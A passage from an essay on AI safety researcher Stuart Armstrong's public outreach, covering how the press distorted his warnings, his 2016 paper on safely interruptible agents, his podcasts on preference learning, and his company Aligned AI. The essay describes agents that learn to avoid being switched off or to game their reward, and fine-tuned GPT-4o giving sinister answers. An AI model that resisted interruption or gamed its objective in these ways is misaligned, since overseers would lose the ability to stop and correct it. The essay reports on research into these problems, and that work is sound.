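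AFP used the lines to support experts who "cautioned against alarmism". It next quoted Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a Paris AI expert, who called Hawking's warning "over the top" and said there was no data behind it. Another expert, Tony Cohn of Leeds University, did not expect full AI in his lifetime. Nick Bostrom, Armstrong's boss as head of FHI, appeared earlier in the article as someone who saw "significant existential risks", so readers who did not know that the two men worked together would have taken them for opponents.

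AFP quoted the book accurately. Armstrong did think the forecasts had been poor, but he drew a different conclusion from that, and later in the book he warns that nobody knows how to make a powerful AI safe. He set out his full reasoning in his GE article ten months later, arguing that the failed predictions are grounds for uncertainty and that this uncertainty is a reason to take the risk seriously.

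Ganascia's objection about data deserved an answer from Armstrong. They agreed that nobody had observed a dangerous superintelligence. Ganascia thought this made the warning baseless, while Armstrong thought it made reassurance baseless too. AFP hid this disagreement by not putting the two positions next to each other.

### The Telegraph story

The most dramatic coverage came from a London debate organised by Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm. Gartner (2015) had announced on 10 June that smart machines would make more business decisions while people's control over them shrank. It had also advised companies' heads of technology to keep "an objective understanding" of what the machines could do. Armstrong spoke at the debate, and the Telegraph reported his remarks in late June. The original article is now hard to find, but the South African site TimesLIVE ran a long version of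 the story.

TimesLIVE put its headline, *'Machines will take over and destroy us'*, in quotation marks, though Armstrong says nothing so definite in the text. The article opens with his warning that humanity "runs the risk" of building computers that will eventually destroy it, even when told not to. It then explains his reasoning quite well. A machine told to "prevent human suffering" might kill everyone, since the dead don't suffer, and one told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". The article also includes his view that the risk was too high to ignore, his hope that AI could solve cancer, depression and boredom, and his doubts about teaching machines morality by example, because humans "would make very bad role models".

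The heroin in the Telegraph story was Armstrong's own detail. In March 2014 he had described to The Next Web a machine that is ordered only to keep people alive and puts them in bunkers on feeding drips. By October, when he spoke to Totally Dublin, the order was to keep people "safe and happy", and the drips contained heroin to make them happy. Either the Telegraph changed the bunkers to coffins or Armstrong did so himself on the night.

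One quotation in TimesLIVE is much harder to accept. It has Armstrong saying "We are almost at the point" of creating an AI as intelligent as humans, but he had spent three years telling audiences that nobody could know this. His own range in 2012 was 5 to 100 years, and in October 2014 he had said that timelines were not possible. In October 2015, about three months after the Telegraph story, he wrote that merely adding a realistic amount of computing power would not turn any existing system into a true AI. The quotation also doesn't fit the rest of the story, in which his alarming future could arrive "as soon as the next few decades".

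He may have spoken loosely, or a reporter or editor may have cut an "if" or a "suppose". A recording of the debate would show what he said. One sentence in a newspaper story is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, given what he wrote so soon afterwards. TimesLIVE's page still has the sentence, without a correction, and Armstrong is not known to have commented on it.

The claim grew stronger as other sites repeated the story. HotHardware's *Oxford Professor Says Future AI Could Enslave Humans*, which credited the Telegraph, said Armstrong believed that people were "precariously close" to creating computers that would wipe them out. In TimesLIVE's version, human-level AI was close and extinction was a risk that might follow. HotHardware combined the two, so that extinction seemed close. It also wrongly called him a professor, and its headline was the second in 15 months to say he was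 predicting slavery. The headline also described the machines sustaining people with heroin drips, which makes little sense without the order to keep people happy.

*Artificial Intelligence Is A Very Real Threat* (Porter, 2015) was even further removed from the debate, as it was a blog post summarising a Daily Mail article that had quoted the Telegraph. In Porter's version, Armstrong had "made a prediction" as terrifying as the bleakest film plot. Porter admitted that he was not familiar with Armstrong, whose views he knew only from other people's summaries, but said he was less worried than Armstrong was. He kept the hope of a cure for cancer, which HotHardware had dropped, so the story did not simply get worse with each retelling.

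### What came from the book

The *Today* interview took place before MIRI released *Smarter Than Us* on 17 February 2014, so the book did not bring Armstrong his first national audience. The table shows how much of the book appeared in later coverage.

| Date | Coverage | Occasion | Trace of the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | The Next Web | None given | Terminator as a bear; no title |
| After 8 March 2014 | HuffPost UK | The Next Web's interview | Terminator as a bear; no title |
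| Spring 2014 | Metro US | *Transcendence* and *Her* | Terminator as a bear; no title |
| May 2014 | Danaylov | An earlier panel discussion | Introduced Armstrong as its author |
| August 2014 | Armstrong, in The Conversation | None given | Link near the end |
| October 2014 | Totally Dublin | The Singularity | Recommended by title |
| December 2014 | Ingham and Mollard | Hawking's warning | Quoted by title |
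| June 2015 | TimesLIVE | Gartner debate | A line from its publicity; no title |

The outlets that referred readers to the book mostly had readers who already wanted to know more. General news outlets report events, and the release of a short e-book by a Californian non-profit was a minor one. The Next Web interviewed Armstrong less than three weeks after the release, so the book's publicity may have brought him to the site's attention, but the article doesn't mention the book. Journalists' use of the image of the Terminator as a bear is weak evidence on its own that they had read the book, because Armstrong also used the image in conversation and they could have heard it from him.

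The Telegraph story is a closer match. In the version that HotHardware copied, Armstrong told the newspaper, "When machines become smarter than humans, we'll be handing them the steering wheel." The same sentence appears word for word in the book's publicity text, which IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, had put on its website by February 2015. The sentence before it, about humans steering the future because they are the smartest, also matches. TimesLIVE printed the quotation without "than humans", so at least one outlet edited it.

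A reporter might have taken the lines from the publicity text, but Armstrong may well have said them aloud, since speakers often reuse a sentence that works. The idea was also common at FHI. According to the Oxford Martin School, Bostrom told Channel 4 News that humans do not hold their dominant position "because we are stronger, or faster". Either way, newspaper readers saw a sentence written to promote the book but were not told about the book.

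### Was the coverage alarmist?

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of technology, published an open letter calling for research to make AI safe and beneficial. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked CNET's and the BBC's coverage, whose headlines suggested a threat to mankind although the letter was mild. The essay complained that neither outlet had quoted anyone who worked on the letter. It said reporters copied old remarks by Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk instead, because calling more experts made the story less frightening.

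By that standard, the coverage of Armstrong was mixed. The Next Web, Metro US and Totally Dublin interviewed him, and their articles were the most accurate. HuffPost UK and HotHardware worked from other outlets' articles and were the only two to claim he predicted slavery. Armstrong made a similar complaint in the GE article, writing that "There might be some risk from AI" often became "AI will certainly kill us" in other people's versions.

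The Popular Science essay also argued that researchers who were extremely worried about superintelligence were a tiny minority and that the press gave them too much space, an objection that accurate quotation could not answer. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had worked on the letter, said that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". He also doubted that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians. That doubt now looks mistaken, since in November 2026 Levent Alpöge released the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The essay was updated after Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and its author conceded that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

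The coffins and heroin in the coverage can also be defended. Goode agrees that much of the coverage was sensational, but argues that facts alone do not bring the public into a debate about AI. The subject is technical and about the future, so people have to imagine something they can neither see nor easily understand, and they need what Goode calls "evocative stories" as a way in. This fits Armstrong's experience of disbelief. The bunkers reached a national newspaper, which a lecture on how hard it is to specify human values would not have done.

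But Armstrong wanted more than attention. "People like to talk about apocalypses," he told Totally Dublin, "but people don't want to do much about apocalypses." His examples teach something only if readers see both the instruction and its result, as they do in TimesLIVE's text. An editor short of space will keep the heroin and cut the instruction that explains it. Armstrong could not control that, though he could have chosen examples that were harder to split.

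Other researchers had similar trouble. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020) retells the computer scientist Stuart Russell's account of a World Economic Forum meeting where he said, stressing that it was strictly off the record, that superintelligent AI might arrive within his children's lifetime. The Daily Telegraph published an article less than two hours later. When four AI experts briefed politicians in Westminster in the autumn of 2015, the organisers invited only a few journalists because they feared Terminator headlines. One of them, Mary Wakefield of the Spectator, wrote in *I, robot. You, unemployed* (2016) that she found it hard to see how anyone could over-hype what she had heard, and that humanity was rolling unstoppably towards "servitude to machines".

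## How did his public work change after 2015, and what effect can be shown?

After 2015 Armstrong appeared in public mostly to explain particular research, first his own at FHI and then the work of a company he co-founded. One paper got him into the news around the world in 2016. After that, his fullest explanations came in podcasts and forum posts for people who already followed the subject. It is hard to show that any of this changed what the wider public thought, and Oxford gave nearly all the credit for shifting public opinion to his boss, Nick Bostrom.

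### The "kill switch"

In June 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind announced a paper, "Safely interruptible agents", about AI agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Such an agent may learn to avoid being stopped if being stopped reduces its rewards, and the paper sets out ways to prevent that.

The abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2016), describes a human operator who may need to press "the big red button". The Oxford Martin School's announcement, *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016), left out the button and described agents that people could interrupt repeatedly without the agents learning to resist. It added that some kinds of agent already behaved this way. Armstrong stressed uses for "many current agents", whose trainers might not want them to learn from certain experiences. In another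 university announcement, *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, Pickles quoted the researchers' reasons for interrupting a robot. It might be misbehaving or in a delicate situation, or its owner might want to use it temporarily for a task it had never learned.

Armstrong and Orseau wanted the agent to go back to work after an interruption and keep learning as if it had not been interrupted, whereas a kill switch only has to turn the machine off. But eWeek's *Google, Oxford Researchers Study Way to Stop AI Systems From Misbehaving* (2016) described the project as "what amounts to a kill switch" for systems that go rogue like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Motherboard's *Google Researchers Have Come Up With an AI Kill Switch* also used the phrase, although it opened with the point that AI need not be murderous or superintelligent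 to be dangerous.

*Google asks Oxford to find the 'off' button*, in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, described DeepMind, which is a company, as a new Google program. It said Google worried that the program might refuse orders and outwit the people in charge. Cherwell asked a student with a summer internship at Google, who thought it unlikely that software would try to harm humans to keep itself running. That is a fair answer to Cherwell's story, but Armstrong and Orseau's problem doesn't require any wish to harm, because a robot that loses points whenever someone stops it might learn to work where nobody can reach the button.

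In its June newsletter, MIRI called the coverage "often hyperbolic" and listed seven outlets, including BBC News and Newsweek. The researchers were partly responsible for the tone, since "big red button" was their own phrase. According to Armstrong's biography at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre on AI and society, more than 100 media articles have mentioned the work. That is plausible, but the biography doesn't list them, and judging by the Telegraph story of 2015, many are probably copies of one another.

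Armstrong later decided that control of this kind could not work without some knowledge of what people value. In a forum comment, he wrote that corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it, "needs a subset of human values to make sense". Most of his later public work was about how a machine could acquire those values.

### What a long podcast let him say

He still gave talks to local audiences. The University of Oxford lists a 2016 panel on extraterrestrial life and a 2019 seminar on AI and international relations, and he spoke to mathematicians about human preferences in January 2020. The organisers of *Superintelligence*, a public discussion that Science Oxford held in 2017 with a group called Philosophy in Pubs, billed him as author of *Smarter Than Us*.

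His most detailed public explanation is in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), which lasts more than an hour. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Armstrong wanted an AI to work out such a function for a person and then act on it.

Armstrong told the host, Lucas Perry, that he had co-written a proof that people's preferences cannot be learned from their behaviour alone, because people are not fully rational. For example, a man who loses every game of chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. His moves are the same either way, so watching more games won't settle it. An observer has to assume something about either his preferences or his rationality to infer the other from his behaviour.

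Armstrong assumed that people's preferences are in the small models of the world they use when they think. Someone going to the cinema pictures the film, themselves and a friend, and judges that the evening is better with the friend there. He called this a partial preference. The judgement is definite but covers only a tiny part of the world. People may lie about such a judgement or fail to act on it, so he didn't completely trust either their statements or their behaviour.

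The next step is to combine thousands of these judgements. The AI must first put each one on a common scale. Armstrong's method at the time gave the best possible outcome a 1 and the average outcome a 0. The AI would then weight each preference by how strongly the person feels it and add them up. In this simple example with invented numbers, someone cares about a friend's company twice as much as about cake.

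| Evening | Company: raw score | Company: rescaled | Cake: raw score | Cake: rescaled | Total (2 × company + cake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema with friend | 8 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Cinema alone | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Home with cake | 2 | −0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The rescaling prevents a preference from outweighing others just because somebody recorded it in bigger numbers. Armstrong treated preferences about oneself, such as wanting to believe only the truth, more gently because he thought they were more fragile. The AI would combine these preferences so that none lost too much. People also have preferences about their preferences, and these could override the defaults. For example, someone who wants to be thin but wants the cake in front of them usually thinks the long-term wish should count for more.

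Armstrong's interest in utility functions was practical. He feared that an AI with circular preferences would drift unpredictably. For example, a person who would swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and maple pie for mousse ends up with whichever dessert the waiter offers last.

Armstrong described human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and thought only the last was really hard to deal with. His example was an elected leader who starts to behave like a tyrant. Voters have one set of rules for tyranny and another for democratic politics. The case fits neither, so they don't yet have a preference about it. A powerful AI could create far stranger cases. He therefore advised against futures in which people's moral categories stop working, though he had no objection to the world of *Star Trek*, where people face choices a modern viewer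 would recognise.

Perry asked whether anything as definite as a preference exists in a mass of firing neurons. Armstrong thought scientists could test this. If someone claims that a pattern in the brain means hunger, but it appears only during sex, the claim is wrong. Perry then cited "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that AI methods that rely on more computing power have usually beaten those that rely on human cleverness. Armstrong replied that researchers in Sutton's cases could check their results, since a program wins the game or it doesn't. Nobody has a set of correct answers for human values, so more data cannot show that the machine has oversimplified them.

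That reply is reasonable, but it also applies to his own method. If nobody can check the finished function against the right answer, neither can Armstrong. He fell back on a weaker standard, that the result should be adequate and not disastrous, and admitted that he still had to work out what would count as a disaster.

Perry was also attracted to the idea of an AI that serves a person's ideal self. Armstrong answered with a story about a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate. Each improved self extends its compassion further, to insects and then to rocks, until the last one gets rid of humans because they damage mountains. He wanted each step tied to the original person. When Perry asked why the present self should have that privilege, Armstrong said that enough pressure could turn him into a Nazi, and he did not want to endorse that future self's preferences now.

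Armstrong volunteered two problems he could not solve. People would probably reject any account of their values that a machine gave them, however accurate, and they want to keep improving morally in ways that a fixed function does not capture. Perry quoted the written version, in which Armstrong gave the plan a 10 percent chance of working and a 95 percent chance of contributing some ideas that would help other approaches.

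In the book he had told readers that a safe AI seemed to require solving nearly all of moral philosophy. Here he described a possible way around that and pointed out its gaps, at a length no newspaper would have printed. A long conversation also makes mistakes easier to catch. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he gave Maxwell's equations as an example of physics that relativity had overturned. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the constant speed of light comes from those equations, and Armstrong switched to another example.

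### From researcher to founder

By then he had left FHI. According to the EA Forum's *Aligned AI*, his new company launched in February 2022 and is a benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit business with a stated public purpose. Its chief executive is Rebecca Gorman, whom he met when she lived in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2023).

The company's main idea, which grew out of the earlier work, was that an AI that learns a goal in one setting must carry it over sensibly to another. Armstrong's example on AXRP was a system rewarded for pictures of smiling people that all have the word "happy" written on them. Once it can change the writing, it can earn the reward by putting "happy" on a frowning face. He wanted the system to notice that the smile and the word no longer appeared together, and to consider both as possible goals. People also extend moral ideas to new situations. He traced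 a fairly direct line from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, although the men who wrote the phrase did not intend that.

In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, a question-and-answer session that began on 1 March 2022, Armstrong (2022) quoted the company's belief that solving this problem is "necessary and almost sufficient" for AI alignment, the task of making AI pursue what people want. A reader objected that AI safety researchers ignored neuroscience, such as experiments in which mice like something without wanting it. Armstrong hoped an AI could learn such subtleties from observations and published papers, so that nobody would have to put them in by hand.

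"Almost sufficient" is a much more optimistic assessment than the 10 percent he had given his 2019 plan. The two assessments are of different methods, and he may have founded the company because he had become more hopeful. But a start-up has to persuade investors and recruits, and he was more guarded on AXRP six months later. He said there that a vague indication of a good outcome would be enough only if the method worked better than he expected, and he called one of his central claims a "strong belief" that he had not proved.

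The commercial interest was plainer in September 2023, when Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that Aligned AI was claiming a major breakthrough in AI safety with a new algorithm. The company tested it on CoinRun, a simple video game. The coin is always at the far right in training, so agents learn to run right and often ignore the coin when somebody moves it. The best earlier software got the moved coin 59 percent of the time, barely better than random play, while Aligned AI's agent got it 72 percent of the time. The company had a patent pending and had just raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million.

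A gain of thirteen percentage points in a video game is a real improvement, but "breakthrough" is a founder's description of it. Kahn illustrated the danger with the death of a woman hit by an Uber self-driving car in 2018, and later explained that saving her would have required a system that understood the new situation the first time. Aligned AI's agent, by contrast, needed about 50 examples with the coin moved, and Armstrong said that the one-time version was still a goal. Gorman was frank about the pressure on founders in EnSpire Oxford's *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, where she advised entrepreneurs to communicate their vision because "that's also what investors are looking for".

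Armstrong also wrote for policymakers. In March 2023 the OECD's website published *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, which he co-wrote with Franklin, Gorman and others. They warned that algorithms sometimes "hack" people's preferences and change the person, applying the worry about manipulable values from the 2019 podcast to a law. The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans some purposefully manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. But many people lobbied over its wording, so the ban doesn't prove that the article made a difference.

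In early 2025 Armstrong was writing about the behaviour of an actual product, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Other researchers had trained it to write insecure code and found that it also gave sinister answers on unrelated subjects. In *Go home GPT-4o, you’re drunk*, he and Gorman repeated the experiment and proposed that the model had lost its inhibitions rather than turned evil, and was behaving more like someone on the internet. They asked it about God and about being drunk, then had an unaltered GPT-4o assess whether a human had written the answers. It rated the altered model's answers as far more likely to be human.

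One of the original researchers replied that their paper had already reported the incoherence. They also said Armstrong and Gorman should have tested the models trained on secure code, to see whether insecure code made the difference. The missing test is a serious gap, because any retraining might make a model sound less polished. Armstrong and Gorman admitted that some of the original results did not fit their explanation. Aligned AI is less cautious on its Bluesky profile, where the feed was active in November 2025. There the company states that getting AI to follow human values "can be solved, and will be solved".

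### What Oxford counted

Oxford had a strong reason to document FHI's influence. British universities are graded every few years on their research, and the grades affect their public funding. In 2021, the research's effects outside academia counted for a quarter of the result. Each university chooses and writes up its own best cases, so the facts may be correct, but no one is assigned to look for weaknesses.

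The University of Oxford's *AI*, the case that covers FHI, credits Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with changing public understanding of AI risk. *Superintelligence* was published a few months after Armstrong's book, and had sold more than 250,000 copies and been translated into 31 languages. Oxford also claimed that it had "reached over 7,000,000 people". That figure seems to come from Bostrom's TED talk, which had more than 4.8 million views on TED's site and 2.2 million on YouTube. These add up to 7 million, but they count views of the talk, and some people will have watched it more than once or only briefly.

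A funder's written explanation of his spending is better evidence of effect than millions of clicks. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, had committed about $115 million to work on the risks of advanced AI since 2015, and its chief executive wrote that *Superintelligence* was one of the things that had changed his mind.

Armstrong has a small place in Oxford's submission. Oxford listed the 2016 paper among its six pieces of research and quoted his DeepMind co-author, who called it "a real pleasure to work with Stuart" and expected further collaboration. The quotation, taken from FHI's own press release, shows that a leading AI company was willing to work with him, but Oxford gave no example of DeepMind building anything differently because of the paper. Oxford attributed the effects on British politicians to evidence from FHI as a body and from his colleagues, including Bostrom and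 Owen Cotton-Barratt.

*Smarter Than Us* does not appear in Oxford's case. This is weaker evidence that the book had little effect than it looks, because Oxford had to base its case on university research and had room for about six references, while Armstrong wrote the book for MIRI and for general readers. Such a document would not record readers whom the book convinced. The book was still used to introduce him. ReligionLink, a directory of sources for journalists, lists him as a co-founder of Aligned AI and the author of *Smarter Than Us*, and notes that MIRI recommends the book to laypeople.
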